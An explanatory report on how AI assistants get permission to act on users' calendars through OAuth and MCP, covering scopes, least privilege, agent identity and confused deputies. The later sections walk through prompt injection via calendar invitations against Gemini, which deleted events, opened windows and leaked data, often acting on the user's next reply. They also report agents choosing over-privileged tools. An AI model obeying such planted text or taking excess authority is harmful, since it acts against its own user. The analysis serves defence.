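The Model Context Protocol guidance defends this fallback by saying that a general-purpose client lacks the calendar-specific knowledge to judge which scopes it needs, so the authorization server and the user can decide at the consent screen. The published list is also meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use. But the same guidance lists publishing every scope as a common mistake, and describes an attack in which a stolen token is powerful because of it. It also warns that users abandon consent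 screens that list too many scopes. The fallback is safe when the server's developer has kept the list short, but a developer who forgot the `scope` field may well have been careless about the list too.

Permissions also grow through step-up. The new request contains every scope the client requested before, plus those in the latest challenge. If S is the set of scopes requested so far and C is the set in the challenge, then:

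```
S(next) = S ∪ C
```

The procedure can add to the client's set of permissions, but no step removes a permission once the task is done. After the client has moved one meeting, it keeps write access when the user goes back to asking what is on tomorrow. The authorization server may grant less than the client requests, and the user may revoke access.

MCP adopted this union rule to fix an observed failure. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, an account from the software company WunderGraph, describes a test of the company's server with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript toolkit. The client had permission to read employee records and then tried to change one. The server's 403 response named the write scope, and the client requested that scope alone. Its new token allowed writing but not reading, so the next read failed. The client then requested the read scope alone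 and lost the write scope. The browser kept opening in an endless loop.

At the time, the Model Context Protocol advised servers to prevent this by repeating the client's existing scopes in the 403 response. Soormally objected that the `scope` field should follow the underlying OAuth standard and describe what an operation needs, not what the client already holds. Repeating old scopes also forces the server to inspect each client's current permissions, even though the client already has a record of what it requested. WunderGraph proposed that clients combine the old and new scopes themselves, and the July rules work this way.

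The argument is convincing about who should keep track of the scopes, but it doesn't establish that one token has to carry them all. A client could keep the read token for reading and use a separate write token only when it changes an event. The July rules let a client handle a scope error in "other, appropriate ways," which seems to allow this, provided the authorization server does not cancel the first token when it issues the second. The developer would have more tokens to manage, but a token stolen during an ordinary read could not be used to change anything.

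The union rule is also worded inconsistently. In one place, the Model Context Protocol specification tells clients to add the new scopes to those "previously granted," and in another to those "previously requested." The two sets differ whenever a user has refused a scope. Suppose the client first requested `events:read` and `contacts:read`, and the user approved only the first. When the client later needs `events:write`, the first wording has it request permission to read and write events. Under the second, it also requests `contacts:read` again, so the refused permission reappears on the consent screen beside one the user now wants.

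Servers can also lead clients to request more access than they need at the time. MCP's security guidance recommends that a server's challenge include related scopes that are often used together, so that users see fewer consent screens, and it permits scopes that the server only expects the client to need soon. Elsewhere, the guidance lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a mistake. It leaves each developer to decide which scopes are related.

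Step-up makes no further checks once the client has a permission. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a permission the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the call goes through. WorkOS points out that MCP's step-up covers only scopes, and that the server has no standard way to require proof that the user is still present before it acts. A user who approves write access at nine o'clock to move one meeting may be at lunch when the client moves another.

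### What a calendar log can show

Suppose the user finds that a meeting on their calendar has moved. The provider's log could list the account, client, operation, event and time, since the token and the request contain all of these. This already improves on sharing a password, because the user can see that the chat application made the change.

An investigator cannot tell from the provider's log why a calendar event was moved, because the call is the same whether the user asked for the move, the model made a mistake or the model followed an injected instruction. The investigator would have to match the log with the conversation in the client, and would learn little if the client had kept no record.

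Narrow scopes make the log somewhat more informative. If the client had only read access until 2:05 and the user approved write access a moment before the meeting moved, the user was probably there and wanted something changed. If the client has held every scope since January, the log shows no approval close to the change. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, servers should log each increase in access with an identifier that links it to related records.

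The client's name in the log can also be wrong. Under the July rules, a client can identify itself with the address of a file on its developer's website. The file proves that somebody controls the website, but not which program on the user's computer is receiving the authorization code. A malicious local program could give the address of a well-known application's file and wait for the code. The consent screen and the log would both show the well-known application's name. To counter this, MCP relies mainly on a warning to the user.

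Even an accurate client name may not show which agent acted. One chat application might run a scheduling agent, a research agent and a travel agent under a single registration. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) uses the term "implicit delegation" for cases where a service relies on the client's identity to infer who acted, and notes that this inference fails when several agents share a registration or when requests pass through intermediaries.

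### Proposals to name the agent

OAuth already has a field for this. Jones and colleagues defined the `act` claim, short for actor, which names the party using the authority next to the person it came from. A token for the calendar might contain:

```
{
  "aud": "calendar.example.com",
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "client_id": "chat.example.net/client.json",
  "scope": "events:read events:write",
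  "act": { "sub": "chat.example.net/agents/scheduler" }
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the user, `client_id` identifies the chat application and `act` identifies the scheduling agent inside it. Without the `act` field, the token has the form the standard uses for impersonation.

To get such a token by exchange, the client presents one token for the user and another for the agent. Delegation in this sense is impossible with the user's token alone. The client cannot count on the agent being named, because the authorization server decides that.

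If the scheduling agent took over the task from another agent, a second `act` nested inside the first can record the earlier agent. That record is only informational, and the service must base its decision only on the user and the current agent. A calendar service therefore could not refuse a change because of the travel agent's earlier involvement, even if the service's operator distrusts that agent.

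Several people have proposed building on this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft there, and an individual draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed including the agent in the consent step. The client would name the agent in its first request, so that the user could approve the scheduling agent as well as the application. The agent would then prove its identity when the client exchanged the authorization code. The proposal addresses both what the user agrees to and what the log shows. The draft expired in February 2026.

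McGuinness's draft, dated April 30, would instead standardise how different kinds of token identify the agent, and add a label showing whether the actor is a person, a service or an AI agent. In its main example, Alice asks an agent to book a business trip. Her name stays in the token as the request passes from her employer to a booking company and then to that company's internal systems, while the name of the actor changes along the way. The draft leaves each service to decide which agents to accept. It expires on November 1 unless McGuinness revises it, and a May draft by Prasad and colleagues (2026) on recording whole chains of actors expires a day later.

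Other drafts mostly combine existing mechanisms. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) joins delegation through several agents with evidence that the user consented. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies current standards to agents without defining a new protocol. Its authors include employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta.

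The IETF does not seem close to choosing. At a June meeting of the OAuth working group, one participant argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Another, Bjorn Hjelm, complained that people were using different words for the same things and presenting solutions before they had agreed on the problem.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard based on OAuth, has done more to describe the problem than to solve it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues that the foundation released in October 2025, discusses agents that delegate to other agents and agents that serve several users at once. The foundation's Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group, which is behind the paper, cannot write a standard itself because its charter requires it to leave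 protocols to other working groups.

Hjelm also presented the foundation's work at a United Nations telecommunications workshop, where he said that existing frameworks can support agents that help users reach their own data, according to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*. An assistant that moves its own user's meetings is close to that case, and the client's name may be enough to identify it for now. A token that also named the scheduling agent would help the provider block one faulty agent without disconnecting the whole application.

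## Scopes: how much a permission allows and whether a smallest one exists

The OAuth example used two invented scopes, one for reading events and one for writing them. Real services divide permissions less neatly. Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference page for Java programmers, lists 17 scopes for Google Calendar. Several of them let a client move one meeting, but each of those allows more than that.

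### Google's calendar scopes

The table lists the main scopes without the long prefix each name has in a real request. A secondary calendar is one a user keeps besides the main one, such as for a sports team.

| Scope | What the client may do |
|---|---|
| `calendar` | See, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access |
| `calendar.readonly` | See and download every calendar the user can access |
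| `calendar.events` | View and edit events on all the user's calendars |
| `calendar.events.readonly` | View events on all the user's calendars |
| `calendar.events.owned` | See, create, change and delete events on calendars the user owns |
| `calendar.freebusy` | See when the user is free or busy |
| `calendar.app.created` | Create secondary calendars, and see, create, change and delete events on them |
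| `calendar.calendars` | See and change the properties of the user's calendars, such as their titles, and create secondary calendars |
| `calendar.calendarlist` | See, add and remove calendars the user subscribes to |
| `calendar.acls` | See and change who has access to calendars the user owns |
| `calendar.settings.readonly` | View the user's calendar settings |

Four of the remaining six scopes are read-only versions of scopes in the table. Of the other two, one lets a client see events on public calendars, and the other lets it see availability on any calendar the user can access.

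Google used to offer fewer calendar scopes. An old revision of Google's *calendar api*, a machine-readable description of the service, has only two, one for managing calendars and one for viewing them. With only these two, a client that needed to move a meeting also got permission to share the whole calendar with a stranger. Another old revision has five scopes.

Every scope that currently lets a client create events also lets it change and delete them, so an assistant that only books new meetings must also request permission to delete existing ones.

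Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they can, partly because users grant limited and clearly described scopes more readily. Developers sometimes have a reason to ask for more. Cronofy, whose software connects to people's calendars, says it needs the full `calendar` scope to create calendars and to set an event's web address. Google therefore warns Cronofy's customers on the consent screen that Cronofy could permanently delete their calendars. Cronofy replies that it has no code for deleting a calendar, which should reassure customers about its own software, but someone who stole the token could write code to delete their calendars.

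If a client hides a deletion tool from its model, the model cannot call the tool, but the token still permits deletion.

### The authority footprint

To compare two grants, a developer needs an exact account of what each one allows. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, takes this from the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish the scopes that each operation accepts. For a scope s, M(s) is the set of operations that s allows. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its authority footprint A(F) contains every operation that at least one of those scopes allows. A task T is also a set of operations, and a grant suffices for it if the footprint includes them all:

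```
A(F) = union of M(s) over every scope s in F

F suffices for T   if   T ⊆ A(F)

excess = A(F) \ T
```

The last line follows from Xu's definitions and stands for everything the client may do that the task doesn't need.

Moving the three o'clock meeting takes two operations in Google's Calendar interface. The client finds the meeting with `events.list` and changes its time with `events.patch`:

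```
T = { events.list, events.patch }
```

According to Google's *Events*, the reference page for the second method, a client needs at least one of four scopes to call it. All four also let the client see events, so on paper each suffices for the whole task. They differ in their excess:

| Scope | Operations beyond the task | Calendars it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| `calendar.events.owned` | At least 2: create and delete events | Those the user owns |
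| `calendar.events` | At least 2: create and delete events | All the user's calendars |
| `calendar.app.created` | At least 3: create and delete events, create calendars | Only those made with this scope |
| `calendar` | At least 20 | Every calendar the user can access |

The counts are minimums, because Google has more methods for handling events than the four counted here. For the full scope, the old two-scope revision shows seven methods for sharing rules, seven for the user's list of calendars and at least four for calendars themselves. If Google has kept them all, these 18 methods and the two for creating and deleting events bring the minimum for the full scope to 20.

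One of the 20 is `calendars.clear`, which deletes every event on the user's main calendar. Another adds a sharing rule, and an outsider who gained access that way would keep it after the user disconnected the client. Counting methods gives these the same weight as one that only reads a calendar's title, so the count is a rough guide to danger.

It also doesn't account for which calendars a scope covers. Moving the meeting with `calendar.app.created` should fail, because the meeting is on the user's main calendar, which the client did not create. Yet the table of methods lists that scope as sufficient. Xu acknowledges that tables of methods leave out limits of this kind.

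For this task the best choice is probably `calendar.events.owned`, but it would not work if the meeting were on a colleague's calendar that the user is allowed to edit. The client might have to search for the meeting to determine which calendar it is on, so a developer who wants to avoid a second consent screen has a reason to start with the broader `calendar.events`.

### What a scope leaves open

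Even `calendar.events.owned` covers every event on the calendars the user owns, not just the three o'clock meeting.

The scope also lets a client do more than change a meeting's time. The client could remove a guest without that person getting an email, because Google lets a request turn off notifications to guests.

A scope also doesn't limit the number of changes a client can make. The user asked for one change, but the same token would let the client make 200. Google's request limits might slow it down, but they exist to protect the service and don't depend on how many meetings the user wanted to move.

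A scope also doesn't set an end date, and a client with a refresh token can keep renewing its access. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers end an application's access only after six months without use, and that a few never end it.

### What calendar applications ask for

Li and colleagues also installed 62 applications from Google's Workspace Marketplace and compared the permissions each one requested with what it needed to do its job. They concluded that 50 of the 62, or 81 percent, requested more access than they needed.

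Doodle, which helps groups find a time to meet, was one of them. It needs to know when the user is free and to create an event once the group has agreed on a time. It asked for permission to see and download any calendar the user could access, and to view and edit events on all of them. That permission also covered the titles and descriptions of private appointments.

The researchers could not inspect most of the applications' code, so two of them judged each application's needs from its description. Some of the 50 may have features that their descriptions leave out, which would make them look worse than they are. As a check, the team picked 11 applications at random, including Doodle, and studied their code or the data they exchanged. Doodle's website received full calendar events, including titles and descriptions, and then reduced them to blocks of free and busy time for display.

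Li and colleagues mainly blame the providers for offering such coarse scopes. In Doodle's case the fault seems to be shared. Google has a scope for free and busy times, which would have let Doodle check availability without seeing event titles. But Google has no scope that lets an app create events without also letting it change or delete them, so even the most careful developer would have had to request more access than the app needed.

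The study also recorded when applications needed access. Seven of the 62 needed data once, during installation, and 36 needed it only when the user did something. These 43 have no use for a permission that works while the user is away. The remaining 19 ran on a schedule, like a digital picture frame that fetches new photographs every day.

Excess authority is also common outside calendars. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's analysis of cloud accounts, in which people and programs used only 1 percent of the permissions they held.

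### When neither of two grants is smaller

Sometimes there is no narrowest scope to choose, because each suitable scope allows something the others don't. Suppose the user asks for a new calendar to hold a shift rota. Judging by Google's descriptions, two scopes would be suitable. With `calendar.app.created`, the client can create the calendar and manage events on it, but cannot access the user's existing calendars. With `calendar.calendars`, the client can create the calendar and rename the user's existing ones, but cannot see any events.

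```
A({calendar.app.created})   includes events on the new calendar
                            excludes existing calendars

A({calendar.calendars})     includes properties of existing calendars
                            excludes all events
```

Two grants are *incomparable* if neither footprint contains the other, as here. The full `calendar` scope would also be sufficient, but its footprint contains both of the narrower ones. A sufficient grant is *minimal* if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. Both narrower scopes are minimal, so the task has no single smallest grant.

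Xu set out to measure how often this happens. Google's published tables cover 517 interfaces and 23,852 methods, and nearly half of the methods that need a scope accept more than one. A similar file from Microsoft for Graph, its interface to email, calendars, files and administrative tools, matches 919 permissions to the addresses where programs send requests.

The tables contain no tasks, so Xu generated some. Each Google task consisted of all the methods for one type of object, provided there were 2 to 25 of them. Each Graph task consisted of 2 to 12 addresses that began with the same two parts. A program then worked out every minimal sufficient grant for each task without using a language model.

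| Source of the tasks | Tasks | No single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Google, methods for one type of object | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Graph, acting for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, acting under the application's own identity | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |

The last row is based on just 24 tasks, and Xu treats it only as an indication. Xu attributes the gap between the companies to Google's finer scopes, which usually cover only one service.

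These percentages describe the permission tables; Xu did not observe any of the tasks in use. Few people ask an assistant to do everything that can be done to one type of object, so the share of actual requests to a Microsoft assistant that lack a smallest grant could be higher or lower than 30 percent, depending on what people ask for. The problem also arises in single operations. For example, reading a list of Google Analytics accounts takes one method and has two minimal grants.

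Xu reports that the largest group of Google Calendar scopes in which none contains another has seven members, but does not name them. The largest such group also has seven members for Gmail, and 18 for Google Chat. Many of these scopes serve different purposes, such as viewing settings and changing who can see a calendar, so the choice between them is clear.

### Comparing by count

A developer can still compare permissions by counting the operations each one allows. Two Graph permissions both allow a program to list and create records of consent, but one allows 11 operations in total and the other allows 355. The first is smaller by count, even if some of its 11 operations are missing from the 355.

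Counting always produces an answer, but it may depend on what the developer counts. Xu gives the example of a program that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two scopes are minimal:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

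A developer who worries mostly about leaks might choose `bigquery`, which reaches fewer services. One who worries about damage might choose the other, which can change less. (It is odd that a read-only scope should allow 61 methods that change something. Xu inferred this from the type of web request, after removing methods that looked like reads, so some of the 61 may be harmless.)

Xu measured pairs of incomparable minimal grants in four ways: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached, and whether the grant includes administrative functions. In 28.7 percent of the Google pairs, one grant was smaller by one measure but larger by another. For Graph, the share was 23.4 percent when programs acted for a user's work account and 15.7 percent when they acted under their own identity.

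This weakens Xu's claim that neither grant can be called smaller for these tasks. In most of the pairs, none of the four measures conflict, so a developer can make a sensible choice. For example, editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel has one minimal grant that allows 6 operations and another that allows 265. The set definition does not rank them, but anyone choosing the one that allows 265 ought to explain why.

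Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but the ratings are too coarse to identify the smallest permission. The permissions with 11 and 355 operations are both rated 4. In the two larger Graph groups, between 67.4 and 74.4 percent of incomparable pairs, in which neither grant contains the other, received equal ratings. Microsoft also gave equal ratings to about 61 percent of pairs in which one grant did contain the other. The main problem is that there are only four levels, and incomparability adds fairly little to it.

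### Computing a small grant

A client does not have to leave the choice to a developer. Xu describes MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues from 2025 that works out a small set of permissions for a model's planned tool calls and asks the user to approve it. MiniScope first determines which scopes contain which others, and did so for ten applications. Where that still leaves a choice, it assigns each scope a cost and solves an *integer program*, a calculation that selects whole items at the lowest total cost while meeting a set of conditions. In outline, such a program looks like this:

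```
choose     x(s) = 0 or 1 for every scope s
minimise   the sum of cost(s) · x(s)
so that    every operation in T belongs to M(s)
           for some s with x(s) = 1
```

Either `calendar.app.created` or `calendar.calendars` meets the conditions for the shift rota. The program will choose the first if the costs reflect access to existing calendars, and the second if they reflect access to events. Whoever sets the costs therefore decides in advance, and the user sees only the result. Xu objects that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best answer is unique, and proposes that the approval screen show the alternatives.

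Asking the person approving to choose between scopes makes sense when that person is an administrator who will live with the choice for years. An ordinary user who wants a shift rota may not want to be asked about two kinds of calendar permission. A client could reasonably use a fixed rule instead, such as preferring scopes that don't touch existing data.

### How models choose

Many agents have several tools, and the model chooses which to use. ToolPrivBench, a set of test scenarios by Yang and colleagues, measures how often an agent uses a more powerful tool when an available, less powerful one would do the job. According to Xu, its scenarios use a scale of five privilege levels, and the reviewers removed any in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous. The test therefore measures whether a model avoids clearly excessive privilege, but not how it chooses between tools whose privileges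 can't be ranked.

Models often choose tools with more permissions than a task needs, even when the excess is clear. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios and 11 agents, in which 6 of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of cases.

Xu's experiment gave a much better result on the same point. Xu gave 285 Graph tasks to six leading models, each from a different company. For each task, the model saw a shuffled list of minimal and larger grants, with instructions to choose the one that added the least authority. Across 1,708 decisions, the models chose a minimal grant 99.0 percent of the time.

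The instruction probably explains much of the difference. Xu's models only had to choose a small grant from a list on which every option would work. An agent in the middle of a task is trying to finish it, and a powerful tool may look like the safer way to do that. The two results also came from different models, so they do not conflict. Together they suggest that models can recognise an excessive grant when asked to look for one, but can't be relied on to do so unprompted.

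The models did less well at choosing among the minimal grants. They picked the grant with the fewest operations in 74.1 percent of the decisions, and one that was smallest by all four measures in 66.7 percent. In 22.1 percent, they picked a grant even though another on the list was at least as small by every measure and smaller by at least one. No preference between avoiding leaks and avoiding damage, as those measures capture them, would justify such a pick. A test that checks only whether the grant was minimal would count nearly all of these picks as correct.

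Some of these mistakes may come from names that give little indication of what a permission covers. Xu tested this in a separate experiment with 1,176 decisions in which every option was minimal. The models saw either the names alone or the names with the number of operations each allowed. Adding the numbers raised the share of decisions in which the models chose the narrowest option from 54.6 to 79.9 percent. With the numbers, three models chose it almost every time, while the other three chose it in 53.1 to 76.5 percent of decisions.

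Models also don't always make the same choice when given the same request. When Xu repeated a set of choices five times, with settings that allow some variation in a model's answers, a model gave the same answer all five times in 73.7 percent of cases. Two users with identical requests could therefore give their assistants different authority.

Parkinson and colleagues propose making authority visible to the model while it plans. Each permission above a small baseline would count against a budget, and the model could give permissions back when it no longer needed them. They have not yet tested the idea. Xu's experiment is mildly encouraging because showing models plain numbers helped, but half of the models still often passed over the narrowest option. A service or client that enforces limits should not rely on the model to save its budget.

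### What finer scopes would cost

If Google and Microsoft offered more scopes, many of these difficult choices would disappear. When two incomparable grants A and B both suffice for a task, the task must lie in the part they share:

```
T ⊆ A ∩ B
```

A scope that allowed exactly what the two scopes share would be smaller than both. For the shift rota, it would let the client create a calendar and do little else. Xu thinks such a scope would be a fairly natural addition to the provider's list in 41.3 to 66.9 percent of incomparable pairs, where neither scope contains the other. In other cases it would span several services in a way that no provider is likely to offer. Dividing permissions more finely does not always help, because scopes that distinguish between particular calendars or folders can create new incomparable pairs.

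The provider has to design, document and maintain each new scope, and applications vary widely in what they need. Li and colleagues mention one that searches a user's email for receipts and another that searches for travel bookings. A separate scope for every such need would leave providers with an enormous list that developers would have to learn.

Li and colleagues built OAuthHub to get around this without requiring any changes from Google. The program runs on the user's computer or phone, holds the broad Google token and passes on only what an application has declared it needs. The developer declares this in a short list of steps, such as fetching calendar events, keeping those with a Zoom link and sending their times to Zoom. Similar filters can restrict what the application can change, and a user can allow reading at first and writing later.

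Eighteen computer science students took an average of 9.1 minutes on small programming tasks with OAuthHub and 18.0 minutes with the ordinary interfaces. They also wrote about a third as much code with OAuthHub. This is evidence against the idea that narrow access must be harder for developers, although the researchers chose tasks that suited their system, and students don't perfectly represent professionals. Adding OAuthHub to a sample Zoom application took 44 new lines of code.

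The user has to install a browser extension or a phone app, which Li and colleagues expect to be the biggest obstacle. The device must also be on when the application needs data, so an assistant that moves meetings overnight would have to wait until morning if the device were off. The broad token still exists, but it is on the user's device instead of the application's server. Anyone who broke into the device and extracted the token would have access to everything the filters were hiding.

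People may be more willing to accept narrower requests. In an online survey with 100 participants, Li and colleagues showed people either Google's usual consent screen for connecting Zoom to a calendar or OAuthHub's version, which let Zoom access only its own meetings. The share who said they were unlikely to agree was 42.5 percent with Google's screen and 12.0 percent with OAuthHub's. However, the OAuthHub screen also explained each step and previewed the data, which may account for some of the difference. What people say in a survey can differ from what they do when they want to join a meeting.

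The number of permission requests matters as well as their size. Parkinson and colleagues warn that narrow grants pass the burden to users, who tend to approve large increases in access so they can get on with their work. They cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it makes it doubtful that one more prompt would catch many bad requests.

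The burden that finer scopes place on the user depends on how varied the work is. Doodle does the same job every week, so if Google added a scope for creating events only, Doodle's users would still see one consent screen but would grant less access.

A general assistant cannot predict what its user will want, but it can start with a narrow permission and request more as needed, which is called step-up authorization. Xu's figures suggest that this need not add much unnecessary authority within a single job. In 23,448 artificial sequences of Google operations, a program that took the narrowest grant at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole sequence at least 98.8 percent of the time. But the user has to answer each request. Someone who asks about free times on Monday, books a meeting on Tuesday and moves it on Wednesday would see two consent screens under Google's present scopes,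 because permission to create events already includes permission to change them. If Google had a scope for creating events only, the user would see a third screen when moving the meeting.

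## The confused deputy: when a calendar invitation gives the orders

A client can use even narrow permissions for the wrong person. Suppose a user approves write access so that an assistant can move one meeting. The next time the assistant reads the calendar, it may find an invitation in which a stranger has written an instruction to delete another meeting. The stranger has no permission to do that, but the client does. A *confused deputy* is a program that is led to use its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

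### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), an account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler wrote statistics about its own use to a file in a directory called SYSX. It could also write debugging output to a file whose name the customer chose.

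The compiler needed permission to write its statistics, so Tymshare let it write to any file in the SYSX directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Every part of the system had worked as designed. Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using for a particular file.

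The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler could have refused any file in SYSX, but some customers might have been entitled to use one. It could have refused the billing file by name, but other files there were sensitive too. Each exception the engineers added to the operating system's rules seemed to open a hole in one program or break another, and the rule for opening a file grew to 14 logical operators. They then let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two.

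Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't give one to the compiler.

A calendar assistant is in a similar position to the compiler because it holds the user's authority and reads text from people who have none. The assistant is harder to fix, partly because the sender of an invitation can suggest a whole operation, whereas Tymshare's customer could supply only a file name. The compiler's programmers also knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. In a model, nobody can identify where the influence of the user's request ends and that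 of the invitation begins. Capabilities would therefore help only if software outside the model controlled their use, as in designs that separate instructions from data.

### The OAuth flaw with the same name

The Model Context Protocol documentation uses "confused deputy" for a different attack, which happens while a user is connecting an account. It involves a *proxy server*, an MCP server that connects many clients to another company's service but is registered with that company as a single client. For a calendar, the attack works like this:

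1. The user connects a trustworthy client through the proxy and approves the calendar provider's consent screen. The provider stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that this user has approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy, gives a return address that they control, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The provider finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends an authorization code to the proxy.
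4. The proxy sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges this code for a token and can now reach the user's calendar through the proxy.

The attack works only if four conditions hold: the proxy uses one fixed identity with the provider, it lets new clients register themselves, it doesn't ask the user to consent to each client, and the provider remembers consent in a cookie. The Model Context Protocol guidance removes the third condition by requiring proxies to ask for consent to each client. They must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and, before sending the user to the provider, show a page that names the new client, its scopes and its return address.

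Since July 28, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has discouraged the automatic registration that the attack relies on, but the MCP project warns that some proxies remain vulnerable. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes sign-in flaws in real MCP servers that let an attacker take over an account with one click. The companies responsible fixed the flaws in late September 2025.

The proxy is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses its standing with the calendar provider on the attacker's behalf. But no model is involved, and a conventional check can fix the problem. The proxy can check whether the user approved the client, which will exclude the attacker's. This check doesn't stop an instruction that arrives in an invitation, because the user has approved the client that carries it out.

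### Why authentication and scope checks pass

Suppose a client holds Google's `calendar.events.owned` scope, and an invitation leads the model to delete Friday's meeting. The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. The token is valid. The user signed in and approved the client, which sends the token to the right server.
2. The call is within scope, because the scope allows the client to delete events.
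3. The service decides whether to accept a call from the token, the scope and the arguments, and has no access to the conversation.
4. The model wrote the call because of text from an outsider.
5. The service therefore carries out a deletion that the user never requested and the outsider had no permission to make.

The first three premises describe how OAuth and MCP normally work. The fourth is a claim about how models behave, which researchers can test.

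The service was correct to accept the call, because the user had approved a scope that includes deletion. But the user gave the client that permission so that it could act for them, and they didn't agree to a deletion requested by the sender of an invitation. Similarly, a house-sitter may be allowed to open the windows, but the owner hasn't agreed to have one left open because a burglar pushed a note under the door asking for it.

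Better credentials would not have stopped the scheduling agent from deleting the meeting. An access token that expires in five minutes still works until then. PKCE stops a thief from using a stolen authorization code, but the author of the invitation did not steal one. A token that also named the scheduling agent would correctly identify what deleted the meeting, but it would not prevent the deletion.

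### Fourteen threats to Gemini users

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested the fourth premise on products already in public use. They attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web and on phones, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, using only their own accounts. An attacker would need the victim's email address and a laptop.

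The invitation first has to get onto the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone automatically, only from senders the user knows, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. The stricter settings would do little against an attacker the victim knows, such as a boss, a spouse or a former friend.

The researchers deleted a meeting by putting instructions in the title of an invitation. When the victim asked Gemini to read out the week's events, Gemini fetched them, and the planted title entered the conversation with the others. The model treated the title as a request from the user and deleted an event at random. The researchers added unwanted events in the same way.

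In many of the attacks, the planted instructions were for the model to wait until the user's next ordinary reply. The user would hear a normal list of meetings and say thank you, and then Gemini would act. This would make the attack hard to reconstruct from a calendar log, since the deletion would come while the user was talking to the assistant.

Nassi and colleagues sort 14 threats into five classes:

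| Class | What the planted text does | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes the assistant's answers in the current conversation | Abuse, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Adds an entry to the assistant's saved memory | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Triggers another function of the product that supplied the text | Deleted or added calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Triggers a different Google product | Opened windows, boiler turned on, lights switched |
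| Automatic app invocation | Opens other applications on an Android phone | File download, location, video streaming, leaked meetings, leaked emails, a worm |

They did not carry out all 14 themselves. For disinformation, they rely on someone else's earlier demonstration. They say attackers could use the email leak to build the worm, which would send itself to the victim's contacts.

### From the calendar to the house

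Gemini divides its work among *agents*, each with the tools for one product, such as Google Calendar or the home-automation service Google Home. A main model called the orchestrator plans the work and starts the agents. To keep the agents separate, Google had allowed only the orchestrator to start them and had kept each agent's working text private.

Neither barrier stopped the attack. The Calendar agent had to give the orchestrator its list of events, which included the planted title. When the victim thanked Gemini, the orchestrator, rather than the Calendar agent, started the Home agent, which opened the windows or turned on the boiler.

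On Android phones, another agent can open web addresses and applications. Nassi and colleagues used it to open a page on a server they controlled. This started a download and revealed the phone's internet address, which gives a rough location. They also made the phone join a Zoom meeting and stream video of the victim. In another attack, they used two invitations to put the titles of six meetings into a web address and open it, so the server's log recorded the titles.

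The authority footprint of a single grant therefore understates what an invitation can set in motion. Where one assistant holds several grants, the relevant footprint is their union:

```
A(assistant) = A(calendar) ∪ A(home) ∪ A(phone)
```

A read-only calendar scope would have stopped the assistant from deleting the meeting, but not from opening the windows. The Home agent had permission to control the windows, and read access to the calendar was enough to bring in the planted text. Whether read access to a calendar is safe therefore depends on what else the assistant is connected to.

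*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides such attacks into the stages of conventional malware, notes that the text planted in an invitation can take effect again each time the user asks about their events, though it won't always do so. Removing the invitation should end the attack, if the user realises which one to remove, but an instruction that has reached the assistant's saved memory would survive.

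### What the 73 percent figure measures

Nassi and colleagues rated 73 percent of the threats as high to critical risks. They adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. For each threat, they rated the possible financial, operational, safety and privacy damage and took the worst of the four ratings as its impact. They then scored six factors from 0 to 3 and averaged them to get its likelihood. For a deleted meeting, the scores they describe come to:

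```
equipment            3    a laptop or phone
expertise            2    a computing graduate
opportunity          3    at any time
knowledge            2    the victim's email address
preparation          3    less than a day
user interaction     2    an everyday question

likelihood = 15 / 6 = 2.5      "very likely" starts at 2.4
```

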